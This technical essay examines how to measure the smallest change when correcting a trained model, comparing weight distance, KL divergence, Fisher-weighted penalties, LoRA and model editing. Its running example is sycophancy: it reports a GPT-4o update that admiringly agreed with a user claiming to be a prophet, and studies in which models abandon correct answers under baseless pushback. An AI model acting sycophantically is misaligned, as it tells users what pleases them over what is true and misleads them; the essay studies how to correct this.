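# What Should Count as the Smallest Change When Correcting a Trained Model's Behavior

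## What it means to correct a model and change as little as possible

Correcting a trained model means changing how it behaves on some inputs, usually because someone has found a fault, while leaving the rest of its behavior as it was. Developers of large language models routinely do this, for example by retraining a chatbot that flatters its users or overwriting an outdated fact. Nearly every correction method includes some notion of a small change, but the methods differ in what they count as small. A developer who wants the smallest change has to decide first what to measure, because a slight change to the model's internal numbers can alter many of its answers, while a large one can alter almost nothing that a user would see.

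Sycophancy is a convenient example of a fault. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as agreement with a user's stance when that stance is false. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model OpenAI then used in ChatGPT, made the problem obvious. In one case described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the model replied admiringly to a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Users found the model almost impossible to disagree with (LaMontagne, *AI Sycophancy*), and OpenAI rolled the update back. A rollback removes the fault along with everything else the update brought, so a developer who wants to keep the rest needs a narrower correction.

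It is hard to correct this fault without changing other behavior. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, asked models a question and then followed up with either bare disagreement or real evidence. Under bare disagreement, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, abandoned an average of 70.5% of its correct answers across four datasets. The researchers then trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers that rewarded keeping a correct answer. On a fact-checking dataset, the rate of unjustified yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers after seeing evidence also fell, by 48.9 to 53.7 points depending on the apparent source of the evidence. Adding examples of justified updating to the training data helped on that dataset, but the two behaviors still did not improve together in 7 of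 16 combinations of model and dataset.

The *original model* is the trained model before the correction. *Target inputs* are those where the flaw appears and behavior should change. In this case, they are conversations in which the user pushes back without evidence. *Off-target inputs* are those where behavior should stay the same, such as conversations in which the user does have evidence, or requests for recipes or computer code. *Spillover* is change on off-target inputs caused by training on target inputs, and *forgetting* is spillover that lowers performance on abilities the original model had.

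### How developers change a model

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called *weights*. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, it picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model further on example answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) takes its scores from a second model, the reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers people prefer. Training on these scores is one way models become sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues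 compared answers that agreed with a user's false belief to answers that corrected it, and found that public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

Any of these training methods can update every weight or only some. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) trains only "low rank perturbations to selected weight matrices" (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*). It freezes each original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

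*Model editing* changes a small, selected part of the weights to update a single fact, such as a named person's employer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, describe two competing goals for it. Efficacy means that the model learns the new fact, and specificity, or *locality*, means that it keeps its other knowledge. *Unlearning* instead tries to remove particular knowledge or memorized text. Researchers usually compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, as Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) do in *CurvDelta*.

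### The constrained form and the penalized form

Many candidate models could remove the flaw and fit the same edit data, yet behave differently elsewhere. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability, because the edit data do not determine which of these models to choose. If the developer does not supply a rule for choosing, the result will depend on quirks of the editing algorithm.

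*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) defines an edit by a set of inputs U and a target behavior h. The new weights must give a function close to h on U and close to the original function everywhere else. The definition also limits the edit itself, either by allowing only certain weights to change or by keeping the change low in rank. Whether an edit meets this definition depends heavily on how closeness is measured. The same weights serve inputs inside and outside U, so some disturbance is usually unavoidable, and the developer needs to quantify it.

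Call that number D(new, original). The *constrained form* of the problem is then:

**minimize D(new, original), subject to the flaw being gone.**

In the method from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the developer lists a finite set of inputs and states linear conditions that the outputs must meet. A linear-programming solver then finds the smallest change to one layer's weights that meets the conditions, or shows that no change to that layer can. Xiao and colleagues swap the objective and the constraint, minimizing the loss on the task while keeping D below a tolerance ε. Their version suits a developer who can say how much drift is acceptable but not how completely the flaw can be removed.

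The *penalized form* puts both aims in one sum:

**minimize flaw loss(new) + λ · D(new, original).**

The flaw loss is high when the model shows the flaw, and λ (zero or more) sets how heavily change is penalized. Liu and colleagues write the general objective of model editing this way. Standard RLHF has the same form, except that it maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a loss.

The two forms can have the same solution, as Shapira and colleagues show for sycophancy. They start from the model that ordinary RLHF would produce and look for the closest model that agrees with false stances no more often than the model did before RLHF. They prove that exactly one such model exists, and that a developer would get it by running RLHF with a modified reward that subtracts a fixed amount whenever an answer agrees with a false stance. The amount is zero on prompts where ordinary RLHF would not have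 raised agreement. The theorem is about idealized training and assumes a reliable detector of agreement. The paper leaves measuring the practical benefit of this minimal adjustment to later work.

The match is looser with real networks. Xiao and colleagues point out that λ does not translate into a tolerance, so the developer learns how far the model drifted only after picking a value and training. The two terms can also push the weights in conflicting directions during training, which makes it hard to satisfy both.

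### Four candidates for D

*Weight distance* is the simplest measure of change. It is the length of the difference between the new and original weights, usually the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Other versions add up absolute changes or count how many weights changed. A related approach restricts training to a small part of the network. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) applies it to sycophancy, using sparse internal features to locate the parts of the model involved. Computing a weight distance requires only the two sets of weights, without running either model. A worry is that weights matter only through what the network does with them. Grosse (2022) writes in *Neural Net Training Dynamics* that Euclidean distance between weights "isn't very meaningful", since neural networks are complicated nonlinear functions.

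A developer can compare *output probabilities* instead. The standard tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q over the same possible outputs y is

**KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)].**

KL divergence is zero when the distributions match, and it is not symmetric. Suppose the original model gives probability 0.9 to correcting the user and 0.1 to agreeing, and the new model gives 0.5 to each. Forward KL, which averages over the original model's outputs, is then 0.37, while reverse KL, which averages over the new model's outputs, is 0.51. Lambert explains that developers estimate reverse KL by sampling text from the model in training, computing the text's log-probability under both models, and subtracting. This requires a set of prompts and a working copy of the original model, called the *reference model*, but no correct answers to the prompts.

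*Functional distance* measures how much the map from inputs to outputs changed. Grosse defines it as the average dissimilarity between the two networks' outputs, taken over inputs. In practice, the developer has to choose a finite sample of inputs to average over, the *anchor inputs*, and a way to compare outputs. Squared difference and KL divergence are both options, so this candidate overlaps with the previous one. But functional distance can also compare activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output.

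*Behavioral distance* measures how often, or how badly, a model's observable answers and actions change on a stated distribution of inputs. The two rates that Ma and colleagues report, for unjustified yielding and for justified updating, are behavioral measures. Computing such a measure requires full answers from both the original and corrected models, and a way to judge whether the answers differ in ways that matter. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" are different strings but the same answer. A count of changed answers also provides no smooth gradient for ordinary training to follow, so it is easier to use for testing a finished correction than for finding one. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) compromises by holding most of the weights fixed for computational reasons, although its stated goal is a repaired classifier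 whose decision boundaries stay as similar as possible to the original's.

Xiao and colleagues show that for small weight changes, the average output divergence is approximately ½ ΔᵀGΔ, where Δ is the vector of weight changes and the matrix G measures how sensitive the outputs are to movement in each direction. Two weight changes of equal length can therefore affect the outputs by very different amounts. Moving the weights in a direction of low sensitivity, which they call low curvature, changes the outputs little. When KL divergence is the measure of output change, G is the Fisher information.

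### An example with two weights

Even in a model with two weights, which change is smallest can depend on the measure. Suppose the model maps an input x = (x₁, x₂) to w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a score for agreeing with the user. On the target input (1, 1), the score is too high by 1. Any change to the weights Δ = (Δ₁, Δ₂) with Δ₁ + Δ₂ = −1 fully corrects this, and there are infinitely many such changes.

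Suppose the two features are uncorrelated on off-target inputs, where the first has a mean square of 1 and the second, which is nearly always close to zero, has a mean square of 0.01. The mean squared change in the off-target scores is then Δ₁² + 0.01·Δ₂².

Minimizing the length of Δ splits the correction equally between the two weights. Minimizing the off-target change instead splits it in inverse proportion to the mean squares, a ratio of 1 to 100, which gives Δ = (−1/101, −100/101).

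| Correction | Δ | Length of Δ | Mean squared off-target change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weight change | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 0.2525 |
| Smallest functional change | about (−0.01, −0.99) | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The smallest functional change moves the weights 40% further than the smallest weight change does, but it disturbs the other outputs about 25 times less because it puts almost all of the correction on a weight that barely affects them.

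Model-editing methods do the same calculation on real networks. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat a weight matrix in the middle of a language model as a store that returns a value for each key. A key is the pattern of activations produced by a subject such as "Space Needle". Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), requires the new key k to return the new value exactly and minimizes the squared error on the keys already stored. The solution adds a multiple of C⁻¹k to the weights, where C summarizes which directions the existing keys occupy and is estimated from Wikipedia text. Setting C to the two mean squares above and k to (1, 1) gives the bottom row of the table. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) calls this the minimum-disturbance reading of ROME, in which the inverse of C suppresses directions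 that many existing keys share and amplifies the sparse ones.

In the penalized form, the same λ can limit the correction much more under one measure of change than under another. Suppose the flaw loss is the squared remaining error on (1, 1) and λ is 1. The best correction removes two thirds of the error when the penalty is squared weight length, and 99% when it is mean squared off-target change. Comparing two methods at equal λ therefore gives little evidence about which measure is better.

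The other two measures would each rank changes differently. Suppose a logistic function converts the score into a probability p of agreeing. For small changes, the KL divergence on an input is about ½·p(1−p) times the squared change in score, so a given change in score counts most where the original model's p was near ½ and very little where it was near 0 or 1. A behavioral measure based only on whether the model agreed would show no change until some score crossed the threshold. If all off-target scores were far enough from the threshold, both corrections in the table would count as perfect.

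The table's example assumed known mean squares and a linear model, so it doesn't show that functional distance is the best measure in general. In a network with billions of weights, a developer can only estimate such quantities, and the approximation behind G holds only near the original weights. *Fora* (Zhou and Xie, 2026) reports a gap in the same direction in a real language model. Which measure best predicts damage to other abilities is still an empirical question, and it is the first of four on which the positions differ.

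The size of a change also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Suppose new users' inputs use the second feature as heavily as the first, so that both mean squares are 1. The measured change in output is now 0.50 for the smallest weight change and 0.98 for the supposedly gentler correction. The gentler correction's advantage depended entirely on the anchor inputs resembling later inputs.

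People also disagree about how far a correction should spread. Nobody wants a model that stops yielding to baseless pushback on the training questions but still yields on all others. Yet strictly minimizing D gives no reason to extend the fix beyond the target inputs, and each extension to similar cases counts as additional change unless someone has marked those cases as targets too.

The last question is which model to compare the corrected model with. The original model is the natural choice, but Shapira and colleagues use two models. They measure distance from the model that ordinary RLHF would produce, and take the permitted level of agreement from the model before RLHF. The choice is harder in unlearning, because the original model contains the knowledge that the correction is supposed to remove, and a model that had never seen the data might also differ from the original in other ways.

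## The case for measuring change in the weights

The best argument for weight distance is that it can limit changes even on inputs nobody thought to test. A developer who compares outputs or answers has to choose inputs to compare them on, and learns little about the rest. Weight distance can be calculated without choosing any inputs. If a model's output depends smoothly on its weights and the weights barely change, the output can't change much either, whatever the user types.

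This argument is exact in a linear model, where a weight change Δ changes the score on an input x by Δ·x. If inputs have length at most B, the score changes by at most B times the length of Δ, and some input reaches that maximum. The shortest Δ that corrects the flaw therefore has the smallest worst-case side effect. In the two-weight example, a developer who knew nothing about future inputs would have good reason to choose the smallest weight change, even though it did more damage on the off-target inputs assumed there.

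The measure is also cheap, since a weight penalty adds only a few arithmetic operations per weight to each training step.

### How far the outputs can move

For deep networks, the guarantee takes the form of a bound. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove one for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Let Wᵢ be the weight matrix of layer i, Uᵢ the change to it, and ‖·‖ the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. If the network has d layers and no layer changes by more than 1/d of its own norm, then for every input x of length at most B,

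**|f_new(x) − f_original(x)| ≤ e · B · (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_d‖) · Σ ‖Uᵢ‖ / ‖Wᵢ‖,**

where e is about 2.718. Nothing in it depends on data.

The bound is very loose because it multiplies the norms of all the layers together. Suppose a network has 32 layers, each with a norm of 2, and a correction changes each layer by 0.1%. The bound then allows the output to move by up to about 370 million times the length of the input. Real outputs move far less. To reach the bound, the signal leaving each layer would have to point in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU could set any of it to zero. The theorem also doesn't cover the attention layers of a language model. It supports the general idea that small weight changes are safe, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular correction is small enough.

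Depth is also a problem in real networks, not just in the proof. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) starts with a toy network that multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b. If a and b each grow by 10%, the output grows by 21%, because the relative changes multiply. With sixteen such factors, it grows by 359%. Bernstein and colleagues then trained a 2-layer and a 16-layer network to classify handwritten digits and shifted every weight matrix by an amount proportional to its size. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the gradients grew roughly exponentially with the size of the shift, while the 2-layer network degraded much less. They therefore propose measuring each layer's change relative to that layer's size and multiplying across layers, neither of which a plain L2 norm over all the weights does.

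### Penalties, low-rank updates and minimal repairs

The most direct way to use weight distance in training is to add (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the original weights and θ the current ones. This penalty is called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". It pulls each weight toward its original value, rather than toward zero as ordinary weight decay does, and the pull is proportional to the distance. The idea dates back to at least Chelba and Acero (2006), and Xuhong, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) studied it for neural networks.

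L2-SP penalizes equal changes equally in every weight, which can prevent the correction. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network to read digits whose pixels they had shuffled in a fixed way, and then trained it on a different shuffle. With no penalty, the network rapidly forgot the old task. With a uniform L2 penalty, it remembered much more of the old task but could not learn the new one properly, because the penalty restricted changes to all the weights.

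A uniform penalty looks better when the correction is small and the data are scarce. In *Reducing Bias in Pre-trained Models by Tuning while Penalizing Change*, Penzel, Stein and Denzler (2024) freeze an image classifier and add a "change network" of the same shape, whose weights all start at zero. They train only the change network and heavily penalize its weights using both the L2 norm, which favors small changes, and the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), which favors changing few weights.

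One of their tests used classifiers trained on photographs of skin lesions. Some photographs showed colored patches next to the lesion, and all of those lesions were benign, so the classifiers learned to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. Average accuracy was 0.865 on images like the training data and 0.801 after the researchers pasted patches onto melanomas. They then corrected the classifiers using between 1 and 32 misclassified melanomas with patches. The penalty improved accuracy on the less biased test set even with one image. With more images, ordinary fine-tuning did as well or slightly better, as long as it stopped as soon as the classifier got the tuning images right. When it ran for 50 more steps, accuracy fell below its starting point. Early stopping is also a crude limit on weight distance, so I would not read this result as evidence against the measure.

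With a single image, the penalty raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on slides of possibly cancerous tissue from a hospital not represented in the training data, while every competing method lowered accuracy.

Developers often treat LoRA as a small change too, but it limits only the rank of the update to each matrix. The update can act in only a few directions, but LoRA doesn't limit how far the weights move in those directions. The evidence on whether this protects other abilities is mixed. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Minifinetuning*, found the opposite when they adapted three small language models to medical, legal and mathematical text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training the smallest model on medical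 text raised its perplexity on general text by 1.7% with LoRA and 1.0% with full fine-tuning, and LoRA also learned less of the new domain. LoRA did worse on both measures in all nine combinations of model and domain. These runs used only 4 million tokens, each repeated about eight times, so the results may reflect overfitting on scarce data more than LoRA in general, though data for corrections is often scarce too.

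Minimal-norm repair uses weight distance in the constrained form. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that looks for the smallest change to a network's last layer that corrects the classification of a misclassified point. A verification tool guarantees that the repair works and is minimal, but only for one point at a time.

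The simplest case shows which other inputs such a repair affects. Suppose the last layer computes a single score w·h, where h is the vector of activations reaching it, and the score on the faulty input is too high by r. The shortest correction to w is −r·h/‖h‖². On another input with activations h′, the score then changes by −r·(h·h′)/‖h‖². The score therefore changes a lot on inputs whose activations resemble those of the faulty one, and not at all on inputs whose activations are perpendicular to them. If the network represents similar situations similarly, this is roughly what a developer would want.

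### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, penalizes moving weights away from their original values, as L2-SP does, but the penalty is larger for weights that matter more to the model's existing behavior. The Fisher information determines the size of the penalty for each weight. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) sets out the main steps of a short derivation connecting the Fisher information to KL divergence.

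Take one input, and let p(y) be the original model's probability for output y. After a weight change Δ, the log-probability of y is approximately

**log p(y) + Δᵀg(y) + ½ ΔᵀH(y)Δ,**

where g(y) is the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the weights and H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives. Forward KL is the average, over the original model's outputs, of the old log-probability minus the new one. The log p(y) terms cancel, which leaves

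**KL(original || corrected) ≈ −ΔᵀE[g] − ½ ΔᵀE[H]Δ.**

The first-order term is zero. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so averaging it under p gives the sum of the gradients of all the probabilities. That equals the gradient of their sum, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. More intuitively, KL divergence is zero at the original weights and never negative, so its gradient there must be zero.

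For the second-order term, H(y) equals the second derivative of p(y) divided by p(y), minus g(y)g(y)ᵀ. The average of the part with the second derivative is zero, again because the probabilities sum to 1. What remains is −E[H] = E[ggᵀ], which is the Fisher information matrix F. Hence

**KL(original || corrected) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.**

Averaging F over many inputs gives the average divergence on those inputs. Reverse KL has the same second-order term, so the choice between forward and reverse KL matters only for larger changes. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same formula for language models and shows that the error shrinks with the cube of the step length if F varies smoothly.

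A model with 8 billion weights would have a Fisher matrix with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number Fᵢ per weight, and trains on

**new loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)².**

Each Fᵢ is the average squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to weight i. With λ = 1, the penalty is the diagonal version of the KL approximation above. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty from Bayes' rule instead. They treated what the old data imply about the weights as a prior for the new task. They approximated that prior with a bell curve centered on the original weights and narrower for weights with larger Fᵢ.

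Dropping the off-diagonal entries discards the interactions between weights. Suppose an output depends only on w₁ + w₂, so that every entry of F is 1. Raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, but the diagonal penalty is 1. Raising both by 1 should give a penalty of 2, but the diagonal penalty is again 1.

Even so, EWC works better than no penalty. On the shuffled digits, it let the network learn new tasks while keeping the old ones. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) split a standard set of small photographs into five tasks and trained a network on them in sequence. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC and 84.9% with an exactly computed Fisher diagonal. It was 84.6% when each estimate used only 500 old examples, and 83.4% with a shortcut common in public code, which squares the gradient of a whole batch instead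 of each example's. On an easier digit benchmark, the best λ for this shortcut was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact method, so a developer can't safely copy λ from someone else's experiment.

EWC can also be combined with LoRA. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty to the product of LoRA's two thin matrices, because that product is the change made to the model. This raised final accuracy on a sequence of image-classification tasks from 83.0% to 87.9%, compared with 86.4% when the two matrices were penalized separately. The usual trade-off remains. When *GAIN* (2026) tested the combination on the language model GPT-2 Large, strengthening the penalty turned 3.3% forgetting on earlier domains into an 11.7% improvement, but the model adapted less well to new domains.

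Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked the Fisher values directly by adding random noise to the weights of a network that played the Atari game Breakout. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values hurt the score less than noise spread evenly. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect did as much harm as the noise on low-Fisher weights. The researchers concluded that their method underestimated the importance of some weights.

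Penzel and colleagues raise a different worry, specific to corrections. A weight may be important to the model's old behavior because it produces the flaw, and an importance-weighted penalty would then protect the flaw, so they penalize all change equally. In one of their tests, on photographs of birds, an importance-weighted method similar to EWC lowered the accuracy averaged over classes by as much as 10 points, while their uniform penalty did not lower it. A developer can reduce the problem by estimating F only on off-target inputs, but the penalty will still limit changes to weights that matter for both target and off-target inputs.

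### Moving along a line in weight space

A developer who has a corrected model can also shrink the change after training. *Weight interpolation* uses the weights θ₀ + αΔ, where θ₀ is the original weights, Δ is the change made by the correction, and α runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the full correction). Near the original weights, the effect on target scores grows roughly in proportion to α, while the KL divergence grows roughly with α². Setting α to 0.5 therefore keeps about half of the correction's effect on those scores, with about a quarter of the divergence. Whether half is enough depends on how far the flawed scores were from the threshold at which the answer changes. If the original and corrected weights are far apart, the approximation fails, and an interpolated model can be worse than both.

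*Weight arithmetic* builds the direction of the correction separately. For sycophancy, a developer instructs the model to flatter the user and records its answers to some simple questions, then does the same with the opposite instruction. The developer then runs two small fine-tunes of the original model, one on each set of answers, with the instructions removed. The difference between the resulting weights, w = θ₊ − θ₋, is used as a direction for sycophancy, and the corrected model is θ₀ − k·w, where the developer chooses k. The subtraction cancels much of what the two fine-tunes have in common, such as the format of the questions.

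Weight arithmetic can reduce sycophancy on questions very different from the ones used to build w, and it can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone. Adding a similar direction to the model's activations tends to generalize less well. Evidence on side effects is more limited and comes mostly from narrow multiple-choice tests. Weight arithmetic also doesn't search for the shortest correction, because the two fine-tunes fix the direction and the developer controls only how far the weights move along it.

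An even more local edit may sometimes be enough. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, examined eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and traced sycophancy in ten of them to the dominant directions of a single weight matrix. Without any training, shrinking the strongest direction steadily lowered how often the model sided with the user in forced-choice questions. These questions are a narrow test, and Ma and colleagues' results are a reason to check whether an edited model still revises its answer when the user has evidence.

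### Rescaling the network

A well-known objection is that weight distance depends on arbitrary units. In a tiny network that computes b · ReLU(a·x), with a = b = 1, multiplying a by 100 and dividing b by 100 moves the weights by about 99 but leaves the function unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues use this property of ReLU networks in their proof to give all layers equal norms without changing any output.

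The choice of units also affects corrections. Suppose the developer wants to halve the output. In the network with a = b = 1, the smallest change that does so has a length of 0.41. In the rescaled network its length is only 0.005, because lowering b from 0.01 to 0.005 is enough. The two networks compute the same function before the correction and the same function after it, yet one correction looks about 80 times larger than the other.

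Fisher weighting largely solves this problem. In the rescaled network, a step in b has 100 times the effect it had before, so the Fisher value of b is 10,000 times larger. The equivalent step is 100 times smaller, so the product Fᵢ·Δᵢ² is unchanged. Grosse gives the general reason, which is that KL divergence depends only on the two distributions and not on the parameters that produce them.

The answer is incomplete because EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix F, and because the approximation is accurate only for small changes. Changing a from 1 to 1.1 and b from 1 to 0.909 preserves the function. If every entry of F is 1, the full Fisher penalty for this change is about 0.00004, but the diagonal penalty is about 0.009. For the hundredfold rescaling, even the full penalty is very large. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to rescale weights that much, so the choice of units is the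 more serious concern, and Fisher weighting does handle it.

Computing F requires inputs, however, so the developer loses some of the protection on untested inputs that made weight distance attractive. Dividing each layer's change by that layer's size, as Bernstein and colleagues do, needs no data and removes the effect of rescaling whole layers, but not the effect of rescaling individual neurons.

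### A small change that breaks other answers

Majd and colleagues object that even a tiny, minimal repair can spoil inputs that the network previously got right. In their example, a network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs, and raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 is supposed to correct the label of the input (9, 0) and break the label of (100, 20). With the numbers they print, neither label changes. But the step does affect the second input about 14 times as much as the first, shifting the gap between the two output scores by 0.14 at (9, 0) and by 2.0 at (100, 20). Lowering the constant term of the second output by 2.1 fixes the example, and the same step then corrects (9, 0) and flips the label of (100, 49).

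A defender of weight distance can reply that the bound already accounts for this, since it grows with the length of the input. Modern language models also rescale their activations at every layer, which keeps a few very large inputs from dominating in this way. But the step is only 0.7% of the layer's norm, so measuring the change relative to the layer's size would not have revealed the problem.

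Fisher weighting helps only if the developer computes it on the right inputs. At (9, 0), the hidden unit that the weight feeds is off, so a very small change to the weight has no effect and its Fisher value is zero. At (100, 20), the unit is on and the value is large. A developer who estimated Fisher values only near the faulty input would conclude that the weight could be changed freely.

Majd and colleagues' own remedy is to minimize the original training loss over a sample of data, subject to the repair, and to add the largest single weight change to the objective. Weight distance then helps choose among repairs that fit the data about equally well. This seems sensible when a developer has representative data. The case for relying more heavily on weight distance is strongest when such data are missing.

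## The case for measuring change in output probabilities

Users see a model's outputs, not its weights, so a developer who wants them to notice no change except the corrected flaw has good reason to measure change in the outputs. If two networks have very different weights but identical output probabilities, nobody can tell them apart by using them. The KL divergence between them is zero, so this measure avoids the problem of arbitrary units that weight distance has.

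A small KL divergence also limits every change in behavior, including changes nobody has thought to test for. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can differ between two models by at most √(KL/2). If the divergence is 0.02 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones), the share of replies with any given property, such as containing an insult or citing a source, can change by at most 10 percentage points. This limit holds only on average over the prompts on which the developer measured the divergence. It therefore covers untested behaviors on those prompts but not untested prompts, which a bound on the weights does cover.

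KL divergence also gives a precise meaning to removing a flaw and changing nothing else.

### Removing a flaw by conditioning

Suppose a developer could check each reply before the user saw it, throw away flawed ones and sample again until a clean one came up. This is *rejection sampling*, and it conditions the original model on the absence of the flaw. Clean replies become more likely, but their probabilities relative to one another stay the same. If the original model flatters the user 5% of the time, corrects them gently 57% and corrects them bluntly 38%, the filtered model corrects them gently 60% of the time and bluntly 40%, which is the same three-to-two ratio.

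As Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor*, no other way of removing the flaw completely has a smaller reverse KL. Let p be the original distribution over a finite set of replies, S the set of clean replies, and p(S) their total probability, which must be above zero. Let q be any distribution that gives all its probability to replies in S. For a clean reply y, p(y) equals p(S) times p(y|S), the probability of y given that the reply is clean. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

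**KL(q || p) = KL(q || p(·|S)) − log p(S).**

The last term is the same for every q. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when q is the conditional distribution p(·|S). So conditioning on S is the unique smallest complete correction, and its size is −log p(S). That is 0.051 nats for a flaw in 5% of replies and 2.3 nats for a flaw in 90%.

This seems close to what most people would mean by a minimal correction. However, if most of the original model's replies without the flaw to some prompt are bad in another way, the corrected model's replies will be too, because conditioning only redistributes probability among replies that the original model could already give. Running the filter on a live model is also slow when the flaw is common. If 90% of replies have the flaw, each answer takes ten attempts on average. Developers therefore usually try to train the model to approximate the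 filtered distribution.

### The RLHF objective and its solution

Standard RLHF does this with a penalty. For each prompt, it looks for the model that will

**maximize E_new[r(y)] − β · KL(new || original),**

where r(y) is the reward for reply y, the average is over the new model's replies, and β sets the strength of the penalty, as λ did earlier. The best distribution has a simple form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Writing out the divergence turns the objective into the average, over the new model's replies, of

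**r(y) − β · log [new(y) / original(y)] = −β · log [new(y) / (original(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].**

The product original(y) · exp(r(y)/β) isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't generally sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, makes it one. Call the result the target. The objective is then

**−β · KL(new || target) + β · log Z.**

The second term doesn't depend on the new model, and the first is highest, at zero, when the new model equals the target. Hence

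**new(y) = original(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.**

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and β controlling how strongly the evidence counts. They also show that the penalty matters even if the reward is perfect, because without it the best model gives the single highest-scoring reply every time and loses the original's variety.

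Suppose a correction gives a reward of −1 to a flawed reply and 0 to any other. The formula multiplies the probability of every flawed reply by exp(−1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Clean replies keep their probabilities relative to one another, as they do under conditioning, and so do flawed replies. As β approaches zero, the total probability of flawed replies also approaches zero, and the result approaches the conditional distribution. Shapira and colleagues' correction for sycophancy, which deducts a fixed amount of reward for agreeing with a false stance, has the same form.

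With β at 0.25, the factor is exp(−4), or about 1/55. The table shows its effect on a rare flaw and a common one.

| Flaw rate before | Flaw rate after | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL of complete removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.046 | 0.150 | 0.051 |
| 90% | 14% | 1.58 | 1.45 | 2.30 |

The penalty and the reward are the same in both rows, yet one flaw nearly vanishes and the other still appears in one reply out of seven. This happens because the correction divides the *odds* of a flawed reply by 55, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into about 1 to 1,037 but odds of 9 to 1 into only about 1 to 6. In Bayesian terms, the original model is strong evidence for its own behavior, including its flaws.

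This is the KL version of Penzel and colleagues' worry that a penalty weighted by importance will protect the flaw, though here the effect is at least easy to predict. Getting the common flaw down to 0.1% would take a β of about 0.11. A developer can avoid the problem by requiring complete removal and minimizing KL subject to that requirement, since conditioning on the flaw's absence removes it however common it was.

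Correction is harder when the original model almost never gives a good reply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the original model gives a reply zero probability, the penalty prevents the new model from ever giving it. Language models rarely assign exactly zero probability, but a tiny probability has much the same effect. A developer would then need to teach the good reply another way, such as with supervised examples.

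### What forward and reverse KL preserve

Completely removing a behavior gives a finite reverse KL but an infinite forward KL, because forward KL averages over the original model's replies, and the corrected model can no longer produce some of them. More generally, the two directions penalize losing an old behavior and gaining a new one very differently.

| Change to the model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
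|---|---|---|
| Stops giving a reply it gave 5% of the time | 0.051 | infinite |
| Starts giving, 5% of the time, a reply that had a one-in-a-million chance | 0.49 | 0.051 |

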